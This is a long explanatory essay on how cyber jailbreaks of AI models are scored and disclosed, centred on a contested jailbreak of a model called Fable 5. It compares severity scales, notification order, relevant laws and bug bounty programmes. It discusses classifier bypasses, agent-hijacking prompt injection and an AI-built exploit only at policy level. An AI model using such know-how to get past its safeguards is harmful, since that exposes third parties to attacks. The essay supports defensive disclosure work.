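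The dispute is therefore about the first axis, specifically whether the score should reflect what the technique produced in Amazon's tests or what it could produce. Anthropic tested what it produced, but its definition of capability gain, which covers the capabilities a jailbreak unblocks, suggests that the score should reflect what it could produce. On that reading, reproducing the report's outputs with weaker models is good evidence for a low score but doesn't establish a zero. Someone would also have to use the technique on flaws that weaker models can't find and see whether Fable 5 still answered. If the classifiers blocked those attempts, as Anthropic's description of the safety margin implies, the score would be zero. Anthropic says the technique exposed no unique Mythos-level abilities, but it hasn't published a test of this kind.

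The scale also has no way to show uncertainty, which was a large part of the problem on 12 June. An official who didn't yet know how far the technique went would have had to guess a single level. Suppose each level is five times as serious as the last, which is one reading of "several times". A Critical finding is then 125 times as serious as a Low one, so a 5% chance of a Critical finding is worse than a certain Low one. A developer could instead report a range, such as "CJS-0 on the tests so far, possibly CJS-3", and the experiment that would narrow it. A government could then ask for a day or two to run that experiment, which is easier to justify than an open-ended order.

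### Publication raises the score

Discoverability is the scoring axis a researcher can change without changing the model. A jailbreak can score 0 on this axis if she reports it confidentially and the developer trusts her to keep it quiet, but it gets the full score if she posts it online. Posting it may raise the total score enough to put the jailbreak in a higher severity level, even though its effect on the model is the same.

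This makes sense if the score is meant to tell the developer how urgently to act, because a public jailbreak really is more urgent. But it also means that a low rating may partly reflect the researcher's discretion. A developer could then cite the rating as a reason to take its time, and a researcher who felt ignored could raise it by publishing. (Moussouris's public description of Amazon's method would have raised its discoverability score.)

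Another problem with Anthropic's wording is that it gives a 0 to a technique that took months of specialist work "and/or" that a trusted reporter keeps confidential. Read literally, this gives a 0 to a technique that an amateur could find in an hour, as long as the first person to report it is trusted and keeps it confidential. Software researchers have learned not to reason this way, because different people often find the same flaw independently. A better score would depend on how much work the technique took to find, with confidentiality recorded separately.

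CVSS already separates the two kinds of information. The *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) includes a Base group of measures for qualities of a flaw that stay constant over time, a Threat group for those that change, and an Environmental group for those that depend on a particular user's systems. When nobody has filled in the Threat and Environmental groups, the calculation uses worst-case values for them. If the CJS scale did the same, a developer would first score a jailbreak as though it were public, then record a second, lower score that applied while the jailbreak stayed secret. The researcher's choice would affect only the second score.

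### What went wrong with CVSS

CVSS measures how bad a flaw could be. Organisations have long used it to decide what to patch first, but that decision also depends on how likely an attack is. A flaw rated 9.8 that nobody exploits can be patched after one rated 7 that criminals use every day. Resilient Cyber, which argues that CVSS scores have had too much influence, cites research finding that patching by CVSS severity alone was no better than picking flaws at random.

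One response was the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a given flaw in the next 30 days. It draws on more than 1,400 pieces of information. Resilient Cyber reports that its third version could help an organisation cover the same risk as a CVSS-based strategy with an eighth of the effort. But EPSS doesn't measure the harm a flaw would do to a particular organisation, so it can't be the only basis for setting priorities either.

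The US government has also moved away from CVSS. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a directive, BOD 26-04, which according to Resilient Cyber replaced CVSS-driven patching requirements with a decision tree called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC). An agency answers questions about the flaw and its own exposure to decide how quickly to act, instead of calculating a score. Judging by Resilient Cyber's criticisms of CVSS, such a method has to consider, among other things, whether attackers are using the flaw, whether they can reach the affected system, and whether they could automate the attack.

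The CJS scale is less open to this criticism than the basic CVSS score because two of its four axes concern how easily attackers could get and use a technique. But it has no axis for whether attackers are using the technique now. Anthropic's earlier outline gives active, devastating use against power grids or banking systems as an example of the most severe class. A less destructive campaign could affect the rating only through the discoverability axis or the discretion to raise the severity level, so it would be better to record active use separately.

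How much breadth should count is also open to dispute. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that narrow jailbreaks aimed at high-risk domains are still dangerous. A severity score that adds up separate ratings can hide this danger, because a narrow jailbreak scores low on breadth. Their example is the Fable 5 case, but people disagree about the danger in that case. A better example would be a jailbreak that only wrote exploits for bank payment systems. Under Anthropic's draft, a developer could use judgement to raise that jailbreak's severity level, but would not have to.

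### Does it matter where the model is deployed?

Resilient Cyber argues that any jailbreak scale will eventually need to cover which systems a model can reach and what it can do without human approval. The same technique is much worse against a model that controls a company's servers than against a customer service chatbot. Kumari reports in *Explained* that Microsoft similarly says an incident's severity should depend on consequences such as unauthorised access, not just on the jailbreak technique.

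These examples mostly concern an attacker who manipulates somebody else's AI system to harm its owner. The CJS scale instead rates the danger of an attacker using the model as a hacking tool against third parties. Such an attacker chooses how the model is deployed and can connect it to whatever software it needs to run exploits. The chatbot's owner and the server's owner face much the same threat from this misuse, so it seems reasonable for the scale to leave out their circumstances.

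The attacker's own setup does matter, because a model that can run programs, see what failed and try again is likely to be more useful than one that only answers questions. The researcher should say which she tested. For the first kind of danger, the developer can't know how each customer uses its model, so each customer would have to adjust the score, as the Environmental group in CVSS allows. Resilient Cyber expects that most won't, since most never did so for software flaws.

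### Who does the scoring?

A developer that rates jailbreaks of its own model has an interest in low ratings. Anthropic is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive use of Mythos. These partners don't all share Anthropic's interests, as Amazon showed in June, but many build or sell AI models. Resilient Cyber warns that people will be reluctant to trust a scale owned by the companies being evaluated.

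The Resilient Cyber article favors moving the work to an established industry body, preferably OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common software risks. OWASP is developing an AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), now at version 0.8. AIVSS covers far more than jailbreaks, including data poisoning (corrupting what a model learns from) and misbehaving agents, and it incorporates SSVC's decision-tree approach. Its founding members include people from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, as well as NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA. The article acknowledges that its writer is also a founding member, so he isn't a neutral judge of where the work belongs. AIVSS is also focusing first on the risks of AI agents, and scoring those doesn't establish how much a jailbroken model helps a hacker.

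An independent scale can still leave out the most important question. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a bug bounty programme for AI models, gives this formula for a score from 0 to 10:

JEF score = 10 × (0.25 × BV + 0.15 × BM + 0.3 × RT + 0.3 × FD)

BV is the share of tested vendors that a technique affects, and BM is its spread across models. RT reflects how well it works across subjects, and FD how dangerous the output is. All four range from 0 to 1. The formula has no term for the baseline, so a technique that works on every model might score close to 10 even if older tools give attackers the same help. A technique that works on one of five vendors and one of ten models can't score above 6.65, even if it gives attackers a capability no other tool provides. The formula is a sensible way to rank jailbreaks by portability, but it would be a poor guide to whether a single powerful model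 should stay online.

| Scheme | Who runs it | What it rates | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS 4.0 | FIRST, an association of incident response teams | Software flaws | 0 to 10 |
| SSVC, under BOD 26-04 | CISA | Software flaws in an agency's own systems | A decision on how quickly to act |
| AIVSS 0.8 | OWASP | Vulnerabilities in AI systems | A numerical score |
| JEF | 0DIN | Jailbreaks on any subject | 0 to 10 |
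| CJS draft | Anthropic and partners | Cyber jailbreaks | CJS-0 to CJS-4 |
| Jailbreak Rating Framework 1.0 | Frontier Model Forum | Cyber jailbreaks | Low to critical |

Giving the scale to a neutral body wouldn't be enough to make the ratings neutral, because only the developer can easily run the model with its safeguards off, and only the developer and its cloud partners can see how people are using it. A developer could publish its score on each axis, along with the tasks, attempts and comparison models used to reach it, and let someone else rate the finding from the same evidence. If the two ratings differed, readers could at least see where.

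### The Frontier Model Forum's version

Anthropic's page still listed the CJS scale as an early draft in late November 2026. By then the Forum had published version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware calls it "strikingly similar" to the CJS scale but couldn't confirm that Anthropic had worked on the framework.

The Forum scores nearly the same four factors, each from 0 to 3. Capability gain and scope make up severity, and ease of deployment and ease of discovery make up likelihood. The Forum also adds the two into a single rating, but reporting both subtotals could help with the problem CVSS had, because readers could then tell a severe but obscure jailbreak from a mild but well-known one.

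Capability gain has more influence than in Anthropic's draft. According to Tom's Hardware, it acts as both a floor and a ceiling for the remaining scores. If this means that a low gain limits the final rating, high scores on other criteria could no longer raise a well-known trick that barely helps anyone to the same rating as an expert-level jailbreak.

A jailbreak gets the top score for gain, a 3, if the model can then carry out attacks about as well as it could with no safeguards. The developer can test this by running the same tasks on a copy of the model without safeguards. For scope, a 3 requires the technique to work, without redesign, on at least two entirely unrelated kinds of attack, such as finding vulnerabilities and writing malware.

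A 0 for ease of discovery means that an attacker would need a lot of money, privileged access or specialised infrastructure to find the technique. A 3 means that anyone can look it up, so publication raises the score. Tom's Hardware mentions no reduction for confidential reporting, so the researcher's silence may affect the score less than it does on Anthropic's scale.

The Forum also says that a jailbreak rated 0 can still be harmful, and that the developer should deal with it through its usage policies and the usual ratings for software flaws. That approach would have suited the Amazon finding, if Anthropic was right about it. The Forum plans to test the framework on different jailbreaks and advises against relying on the ratings until then.

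## Who should be told first?

The researcher has to choose whom to tell before anyone has agreed on a severity rating, which recipients use to decide how fast to act. In the web server example, her transcript contains both a jailbreak and a software flaw. At least five kinds of recipient might want it: the model's developer, the government, a neutral coordinator, the web server's maintainer, and other developers whose models may have the same weakness. She could eventually tell all of them, but the order matters because each can act before the next has heard anything, for example by patching the flaw, closing her account or ordering the model offline.

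### The developer or the government

The best reason to tell the developer first is that nobody else can change the safeguards. The developer can also search its records to see whether other people have used the technique. Anthropic keeps customer data from Fable 5 for 30 days, partly to investigate jailbreaks. If a researcher spends five weeks deciding whom to tell, the records of the earliest misuse may be gone.

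However, a developer that is told first has to judge how serious a flaw in its own product is. If it calls the finding minor and does nothing, nobody else may ever learn of it. Anthropic may well have been right to call Amazon's jailbreak minor, but a developer would be tempted to say the same of a serious one.

Government evaluators such as CAISI and UK AISI have no product to defend, and they can compare models from several companies. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, tells agencies to build a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A government can also warn banks and power companies about a threat, whereas a developer may not know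 whom to call.

A government can't retrain a classifier, and it can act forcefully without giving reasons, as the Commerce Department did in June. The NSA both protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones, so part of the government may want a software flaw to stay unpatched. A researcher outside the United States may also have doubts about giving a foreign government a working attack.

The choice of official also matters. According to press accounts, Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury Secretary, and none of the accounts mentions a report to CAISI. An evaluator such as CAISI would normally try to reproduce a jailbreak, while a cabinet member is more likely to ask whether the model should stay online. Going to the Treasury was less strange than it looks, because nine days earlier the President had told the department to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws.

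A report to senior officials can have consequences far out of proportion to the finding. Section 3 of the June order says that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licensing system for new models. Yet after the Fable 5 shutdown, an official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would need to go through the administration. Researchers should therefore tell the developer first about most jailbreaks. They should tell government evaluators at the same time if the developer can't contain the harm alone, for example when attackers are already using the technique against a power grid.

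### The maintainer and everyone downstream

If a study finds both a flaw in a web server and a jailbreak for an AI model, the researchers should report the flaw to the server's maintainer and the jailbreak to the model's developer on the same day, since each can be fixed without waiting for the other.

Telling only the maintainer is often not enough. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) describes a flaw that Xinyang Ge of Anthropic reported in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The flaw could let an attacker take over some servers through the network without logging in, and Anthropic says Claude wrote a working demonstration. The kernel's developers released a fix in mid-October, but Ubuntu and Red Hat, two of the best-known Linux distributions, still listed their versions as vulnerable on 31 October. By then Marcus Hutchins had found about 2.1 million servers reachable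 through the networking feature involved, and had seen what seemed to be scans for the flaw.

The researcher should therefore ask the maintainer who else distributes the software and when those distributors will get the patch. Even after that, many users will be slow to install it. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) cites an assessment by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, in which 45% of surveyed IT service providers took more than three months to apply critical patches to critical systems.

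A model can also produce more findings than a maintainer can read. In October, OpenAI ran an unreleased model on the Linux kernel for ten days. The model found 2,300 possible flaws and wrote 948 working exploits that give an ordinary user full control of the machine, at about $1,279 each. OpenAI says it is reporting the most critical flaws first. That is probably the right order, but some of the later reports may be out of date before anyone reads them, because other contributors patched more than 100 similar flaws while the scan was running.

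The backlog of unpatched flaws is a good argument against sending unchecked reports. In July, Katie Moussouris wrote in Luta Security's *Gold Eagle* that maintainers had patched only 97 of nearly 1,600 valid flaws listed on Anthropic's disclosure dashboard. ProjectDiscovery found, according to Help Net Security, that nearly half of security teams at organisations with at least 5,000 employees close or postpone some reports because they lack the time to verify them fully. Maintainers are more likely to act on a report they can reproduce in five minutes.

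### Neutral coordinators and rival developers

A coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) doesn't sell a model, can't ban anyone, and has experience dealing with several vendors at once. A reporter can use a pseudonym on CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Reporting Form* and ask CERT/CC not to give vendors her contact details. The form has fields for the product's version number and the access an attacker would need, which both make sense for a jailbreak. It has no field for how often the technique works, so she would have to put that in the description.

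Telling a coordinator first can delay the repair. In August, Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) warned that, without more funding, reports sent to CERT/CC might wait weeks or months. Anthropic retrained its classifier in less than three weeks, so a report might wait longer to be read by a coordinator than the developer would take to fix the problem. Coordinators are more useful when several companies have to agree on a date, or when one of them doesn't answer.

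If the jailbreak works on other companies' models, users of those models are also at risk. But telling rival developers gives each of them a method that works against a competitor, and each extra recipient might leak it. A rival could also use early notice for marketing. According to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), a handful of companies got early warning in 2014 of Heartbleed, a severe flaw in widely used encryption software. They then advertised that their own services were safe, while Linux distributions had to start their response from scratch.

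Researchers and companies often mark shared reports with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that show who may see them. TLP:RED limits a report to named recipients, TLP:AMBER to an organisation and those of its clients who need to know, and TLP:GREEN to a trusted community, while TLP:CLEAR lets anyone see it. The labels have no legal force. Hackaday describes a flaw called php2shell that leaked a day early in October. According to the security company Akamai, a researcher then published a reconstruction before a patch existed, and attackers began trying to use it before most administrators knew about the problem.

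The researcher should contact a rival developer only after she has shown that the technique gets past that company's safeguards. Giving every affected developer the same publication date would also help, so that none can announce its fix while the others are still exposed.

### What does a cloud provider owe, and to whom?

Amazon is a third-party researcher with unusually many connections to Anthropic, the developer whose AI it tested. It sells access to Claude and builds its own models. According to The Decoder, Anthropic trains and runs its models partly on Amazon's chips. GeekWire reports that Amazon has invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023 and plans to invest up to $20 billion more. Amazon also advises governments on security risks.

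Amazon's interests conflict. It loses money as an investor and as a seller when Anthropic's best model is offline, but it may gain as a competitor. There is no public evidence that Amazon wanted to hurt a rival, and this would have been an expensive way to do it. But even if everyone meant well, the conflict left officials to decide how far to trust Amazon's warning, and Anthropic to wonder whether its largest partners would take the next jailbreak to the White House too.

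Like any researcher, the provider owes the developer prompt notice, the full evidence, and a chance to correct factual errors before others act on them. It should probably be more careful than an independent researcher because it has far more influence. For example, it can bring up a transcript during a scheduled call with White House officials, which an academic couldn't do.

A model provider's customers include people who use the model and people whose systems an attacker might target, and many companies are both. They need a warning if a jailbreak puts their own systems at risk, and as much notice as possible before a model becomes unavailable. They can also expect the provider to treat all the models it sells alike. If it reports a jailbreak of a competitor's model to the government, it should do the same for an equally severe jailbreak of its own model. Amazon has not said publicly whether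 it ran the same tests on its own models.

A provider must obey the law and should answer officials' questions honestly. If it sees an attack in progress, it should volunteer what it knows. Its duty to the state is less clear when it has found only a possible route to misuse. Amazon says governments often seek its advice. That is a good answer if officials asked about Fable 5, but it doesn't explain why Amazon's chief executive would raise the subject himself.

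Amazon could also have taken a less drastic step and stopped selling Fable 5 through its own cloud while Anthropic investigated. That would have protected some potential victims without taking the model away from everyone, though attackers could still have used Anthropic's own products.

A few safeguards would make these conflicts easier to manage:

- A written policy, published in advance, would say who hears first about a jailbreak of any model the provider sells, including its own. Observers could then check whether the provider had followed its own rules. A vague exception for "national security" would make the policy nearly useless.
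- A dated record would show when the provider contacted each recipient, what it sent and what they replied. The provider could also publish a hash, a short code computed from the report, which would later prove that nobody had altered the text. This costs almost nothing, and it would have settled the open question of when Amazon told Anthropic.
- Simultaneous reporting would give the developer and the government the same document at the same time. The developer would lose its head start, so this makes sense only for severe findings.
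- The people who test other companies' models could work separately from those who sell the provider's own, and their reports could state the provider's financial interests.

Simultaneous reporting would probably have helped most in June, because Anthropic and the officials could at least have argued about the same document. It wouldn't have settled how serious the finding was.

### Google and the exploit with no named model

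In May 2026, Google found an exploit that criminals had apparently built with AI and were planning to use. According to Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI*, the target was a popular open-source tool for managing computer systems. The tool's code contained a mistaken assumption about whom to trust, so an attacker who already had a valid password could skip the second login check, such as a code sent to a phone.

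Google's researchers inferred the use of AI from the exploit, which contained tutorial-style comments, unusually tidy textbook code, and a CVSS severity score that the model had apparently made up. These are reasonable clues, but a person could imitate them, and they don't identify a particular model.

Google told the affected company and law enforcement, and says it disrupted the operation before any damage occurred, according to an Associated Press report carried by WTOP. Google didn't name the model, and said only that it was most likely neither its own Gemini nor Anthropic's Mythos.

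Telling the maintainer first was sensible because the criminals were preparing to attack many targets quickly and the maintainer was in the best position to close the hole. Repairing the model's safeguards would not have stopped an exploit that already existed. Amazon, by contrast, had found a way to misuse a model, but no one has shown that it found an attack, so Anthropic was the right party to tell first.

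Google also had good reason not to name the model if it wasn't sure which one the criminals had used. A wrong guess could have led to a shutdown like the one in June. If Google did know, its silence may have kept the developer from closing the criminals' accounts and improving its safeguards, though Google may have told the developer privately. If the criminals were running an open-weight model on their own machines, its developer could have done little.

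Google also builds and sells models, so its conflict of interest resembles Amazon's. It cleared its own model without giving outsiders evidence they could check. The conclusion may be right, since Google can presumably search Gemini's records, but it would be more convincing if Google had explained how it ruled Gemini out.

### What the law requires

None of the main reporting rules requires an independent researcher to tell a government about a jailbreak. They mostly bind companies, and several apply only after an attack or serious harm has occurred.

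| Rule | Who must report | What they must report | To whom, and how fast | Outside researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's rules on flaws in network products (2021) | Providers of the products | Flaws in their own products | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, within 2 days | No general duty to report, but limits on publication and on sharing abroad |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers | Flaws under attack and severe security incidents | National response team and ENISA, first warning within 24 hours | May report voluntarily |
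| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | The EU's AI Office, without undue delay | No duty |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days | May report voluntarily |
| US Executive Order 14409, Sec. 2(d) | Nobody | Participation is voluntary | No deadline for companies or researchers | No duty |

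The Chinese rules affect researchers most. With narrow exceptions, researchers may not publish a flaw before a patch is available, and they may not share an unpublished flaw with any foreign organisation or person except the product's provider. A Chinese researcher who found a flaw in a foreign web server could therefore tell its maintainer, but sending the details to CERT/CC would be legally risky. Whether a jailbreak counts as a flaw in a network product is less clear.

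In 2021, engineers at Alibaba Cloud found Log4Shell, the flaw from Anthropic's severity example, and reported it to the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains the logging library. That December, China's ministry suspended a cybersecurity partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company hadn't promptly told the ministry as well. The two-day duty covers a company's own products, so the ministry seems to have expected more from its partner than the rules required.

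Manufacturers' reporting duties under the EU Cyber Resilience Act began in September 2026. The researcher's test on her own server wouldn't trigger them, because no attacker was involved. But if she sends the manufacturer convincing evidence that criminals are using the flaw, its 24 hours to report may start when it reads her message. Help Net Security notes that companies still have to decide what counts as becoming aware of an exploited flaw. An unpaid volunteer who maintains free software is generally not a "manufacturer" under the Act.

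The EU AI Act's reporting duty covers incidents that lead to serious harm, such as a death or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Providers of high-risk AI systems have a separate duty. California's SB 53 is also aimed at extreme cases. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers a cyberattack only if the model acted without meaningful human oversight and the attack involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. If a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

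On the public evidence, Amazon's finding met none of these conditions. Neither law would have required Anthropic to report it, and neither imposes a duty on Amazon for testing another company's model.

### Is the US clearinghouse operating?

Section 2(d) of the June order directed the Treasury to form a clearinghouse within 30 days to coordinate scanning for software flaws, check them, and help distribute patches. The administration launched it on 14 July, 12 days late, under the name Gold Eagle. The White House (2026) said at the time that the clearinghouse had already begun to take in and prioritise flaws. Officials were still building a way to pass them on without leaks, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

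Outsiders can't yet judge how well the clearinghouse works. Gold (2026) reported in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* that the White House would not say which companies were taking part. Mondaq's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative For Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* notes that the announcement also doesn't specify how long participants will keep findings private, or whether a software company may warn its own customers. Moussouris wants the clearinghouse to measure how fast people patch flaws with and without it, since otherwise nobody will know whether it helped.

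Gold Eagle's legal basis may be fragile. A senior official told The Record that it depended on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which was due to expire in September unless Congress renewed it. That law protects companies from some legal claims when they share information about threats. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*, Shane Barney, a former government security official, said companies had seen little detail about how the government would protect those that report flaws. A company planning to report an unpatched flaw should check the current law first.

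Politicians disagree about whether participation should be voluntary. At a Senate hearing on 3 June, Mark Warner argued that a voluntary system would put banks and national security at risk, and said an earlier draft had been stronger. Bessent replied that the only change was to cut the deadline for setting up the clearinghouse from 90 days to 30 (FedScoop, *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout*, 2026).

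For a researcher, the bigger limitation is that the order mentions only software flaws, so it covers the web server error but not the jailbreak. Even for software flaws, the clearinghouse is rarely the best place to report first. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security firm Chainguard, told Cybersecurity Dive that people would go there when a flaw needed national coordination. Moussouris warns that a central collection of unpatched flaws is also an attractive target for hackers.

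Reports reach Gold Eagle through VINCE, CERT/CC's online reporting system. CISA, which helps run the clearinghouse, has been moving to its own portal, VINCE-NT. According to CERT/CC's reporting form, anyone who wants CISA to act on a report must use the new portal after 17 November 2026. A researcher who still uses VINCE after that date may reach CERT/CC but not CISA.

### What developers have promised to pass on

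Telling a developer may now also mean telling the government. When the export controls ended, Anthropic promised to investigate significant jailbreaks quickly and notify the appropriate officials. It also promised to let the government test the new safeguards Anthropic builds in response, share its reports on attackers before publication, and take part in the clearinghouse. A new team would watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock.

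These promises address the government's complaint that Anthropic hadn't taken Amazon's finding seriously. But Anthropic hasn't said what makes a jailbreak "significant", how quickly it must notify officials, or which agency it will notify. It could use the CJS scale to set a threshold, for instance by giving notice within a day for any jailbreak rated High or Critical. The commitment is voluntary and covers only the US government. A researcher who cares where her transcript ends up should ask Anthropic what it will pass on and whether it will include her name.

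Developers can also warn each other through the Frontier Model Forum, whose members signed an agreement in 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities of frontier models. Amazon is a member, so it could have raised the Fable 5 jailbreak there, but neither Amazon nor the model's developer has said whether it did. If a technique works on several members' models, sharing it through the Forum could save the researcher from having to report it to each developer separately.

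The researcher shouldn't rely completely on the Forum's members to warn each other, because they compete and outsiders can't see what they share or how fast. Developers outside the Forum would still need separate warnings, and FAR.AI's tests suggest that an attacker would start with the least protected models. She should ask the first developer which others it has told, then contact the rest herself.

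### A workable order of notice

Lorenc expects that every flaw will eventually come with "some flowchart about who you tell in what order". For an ordinary finding, with no sign that attackers know about it, the arguments above suggest something like this:

1. Send the jailbreak to the developer and any software flaw to its maintainer on the same day. Each report should contain only what that recipient needs.
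2. Keep a dated record, and propose a date for publication.
3. If the finding looks severe, send the same report to a government evaluator such as CAISI or UK AISI, and tell the developer. The report should say what the tests did not cover.
4. Once the technique has worked on another company's model, tell that company too, and agree on one date for everybody.
5. Ask a coordinator to take over if there are more companies than one person can manage.

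If an attack is in progress, the order changes, and the researcher should first contact whoever can stop it, usually the targeted organisation and the maintainer, by phone if possible. If the attackers are using a hosted model, the researcher should tell its developer within hours so that it can close their accounts, and also tell the cloud provider if the attackers bought access through one. Law enforcement or the national response team should hear the same day. Nobody should delay a warning to get a severity rating or to find out which model the attackers used.

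If the developer doesn't respond, the researcher should first confirm that it received the report. She can try another official channel or ask a cloud provider that hosts the model to pass on a message. Anthropic gives maintainers 15 days to answer before it looks for an outside coordinator, and that seems a reasonable limit for an ordinary jailbreak too. For a severe jailbreak, two or three days is long enough, after which she should send the full report to a government evaluator and a coordinator at the same time.

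A developer that replies but disputes the findings should get a chance to show its evidence, and an evaluator or another researcher whom both sides accept can then repeat the tests. If the developer still refuses to act on a severe jailbreak, a cloud provider can suspend the model on its own service while the dispute continues.

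## How can an outside researcher report a finding, and with what protection?

AI developers usually have one channel for reporting flaws in their software and another for reporting bad answers from their models. A developer may reject a jailbreak sent to the software channel as out of scope. It may pay nothing for a report sent to the other channel, and its promise not to sue may not cover what the researcher did to find the jailbreak.

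### Where can she send a jailbreak?

Anthropic has the most suitable channel for cyber findings. When it brought Fable 5 back, it opened a programme for researchers to report possible cyber jailbreaks of the model through HackerOne, which handles vulnerability reports for companies. El lado del mal calls the programme a bug bounty, a scheme that pays for valid reports, but Anthropic's two posts about it don't mention rewards, response times or rules on publication. A researcher should ask about all three before testing.

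An outside researcher should also check that her finding qualifies as a cyber risk. Anthropic doesn't count getting Claude to reveal its system prompt, the standing instructions the model works under, and its cyber classifiers don't cover game cheating or ordinary fraud. Talking the model out of a refusal isn't enough either. After a researcher posted a supposed jailbreak of Fable 5, a spokesperson told SecurityWeek that the classifiers work separately from the model, so the post hadn't shown a bypass of the core safeguards. By that standard, a researcher has to show that the classifiers failed and that the answer would really help an attacker.

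Anthropic's other channels suit a cyber jailbreak less well. Under its policy of 7 May 2026, Anthropic excludes jailbreaks from its general bug bounty and asks researchers to email them instead. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) lists a different email address for jailbreaks. The *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) pays for universal jailbreaks and gives testers free access to the latest model with its live classifiers, but testers must apply, and the jailbreak must get the model to answer a set of harmful biology questions. The top reward is $35,000, up from $15,000 in an invitation-only version in 2024.

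OpenAI opened a public Safety Bug Bounty in March 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026), the program covers problems such as hidden text that hijacks an AI agent, provided the researcher can reproduce the behaviour at least half the time. Jailbreaks are out of scope. OpenAI will consider other flaws case by case if they open a direct path to "user harm" and have a discrete remedy. A cyber jailbreak is a poor fit for that exception because the person harmed is usually not the user, and retraining a classifier barely counts as a discrete remedy.

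OpenAI pays for biology jailbreaks through a private programme and recently doubled the reward for a universal one to $50,000. That is still less than a third of the $172,000 maximum in its main bug bounty, which Pogorelec (2026) says in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* is for exceptional critical findings.

Longpre and colleagues say that Google defines four categories of prompt attack, accepts three in its AI bounty, and sends content violations elsewhere. When Google launched the programme in October 2025, it asked people to report jailbreaks through the feedback tools in its products. Microsoft's AI bounties mostly reward flaws with a conventional security consequence, such as exposing another customer's data. In November 2025 Amazon announced an invitation-only bounty for its Nova models that covers cybersecurity. A jailbreak of Claude should go to Anthropic,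 even if the researcher reached Claude through one of these companies.

| Channel | Cyber jailbreaks | Top reward |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Fable 5 programme | Accepted | Not announced |
| Anthropic, general bug bounty | Excluded; report by email | None for jailbreaks |
| Anthropic, model safety bounty | Universal jailbreaks, tested on biology | $35,000 |
| OpenAI, Safety Bug Bounty | Excluded, with possible exceptions | Case by case |
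| OpenAI, private biology bounty | Universal jailbreaks, tested on biology | $50,000 |
| Google, AI bounty | Excluded | $30,000 in 2025 |
| Microsoft, AI bounties | Mainly flaws with a security consequence | $30,000 in 2025 |
| Amazon, Nova bounty | Accepted from invited researchers | $25,000 in 2025 |

The biology programmes set a fixed test, so the company can tell whether someone has passed it. For cyber jailbreaks, a developer would first have to decide how much to pay for a given amount of uplift, and the severity scales that could settle this are only drafts.

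### When will she hear back, and may she publish?

Anthropic promises to acknowledge a report of a flaw in its software within three business days, but it sets no deadline for fixing the flaw. It says it fully supports a researcher's right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing. Under the same policy, though, she may not reveal even the existence of the flaw to the public or a third party until she has Anthropic's written confirmation, and there is no date after which she may publish without it.

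When Anthropic reports flaws to others, it sets the disclosure deadline itself. A researcher who finds a serious jailbreak could reasonably ask Anthropic to accept the new 30-day limit it gives them.

The rule against telling third parties also makes it hard to report a severe finding to the developer and a government evaluator at the same time, as researchers should. It is unclear whether Anthropic applies the rule to jailbreaks, which people are still invited to report even though the policy excludes them from the bounty.

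Confidentiality agreements are stricter. Participants in Anthropic's model safety bounty may say that the programme exists and that they take part in it, but they need Anthropic's permission to disclose any jailbreak outside the programme, even one that Anthropic has already fixed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* also puts every prompt, answer, finding and message under a non-disclosure agreement.

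Suppose a participant finds that her jailbreak of Claude also works on a rival's model. In its general policy, Anthropic promises never to stop researchers from reporting similar flaws to other companies, but the model safety agreement, on its face, forbids her to share the jailbreak without consent. Before signing, a researcher should ask for written exceptions that let her warn other affected developers and answer a government evaluator's questions. If Anthropic refuses, she has to decide whether the free access and possible reward are worth the restriction.

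### Account bans

Developers use automated systems to enforce their usage policies, and a researcher testing a jailbreak sends much the same requests as a criminal would, so the developer may ban her before she has reported anything. She would lose access to the model she was testing, and possibly to her saved conversations and other work on the account.

In its safe harbour, Anthropic promises not to take legal action over good-faith research that follows its policy, but it doesn't say whether the researcher can keep her account. It also reserves the sole right to decide whether she acted in good faith. To qualify, she must report unconditionally, must not demand payment for the report, and must not live in a country under US sanctions.

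Anthropic's Responsible Disclosure Policy explicitly excludes adversarial testing of models. People who find a vulnerability in Anthropic's website therefore have a fairly clear promise of protection. Anthropic invites people who jailbreak Claude to report it by email, but doesn't make them the same promise.

A researcher who uses a model through a cloud provider is also subject to that provider's terms. Anthropic's policy doesn't cover systems that other companies own or operate, so someone who tests Claude on Amazon's cloud may need permission from both companies. The researcher can lower the risk by writing to the developer before testing, using a separate account, and keeping a copy of their results outside that account.

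### What does US law say?

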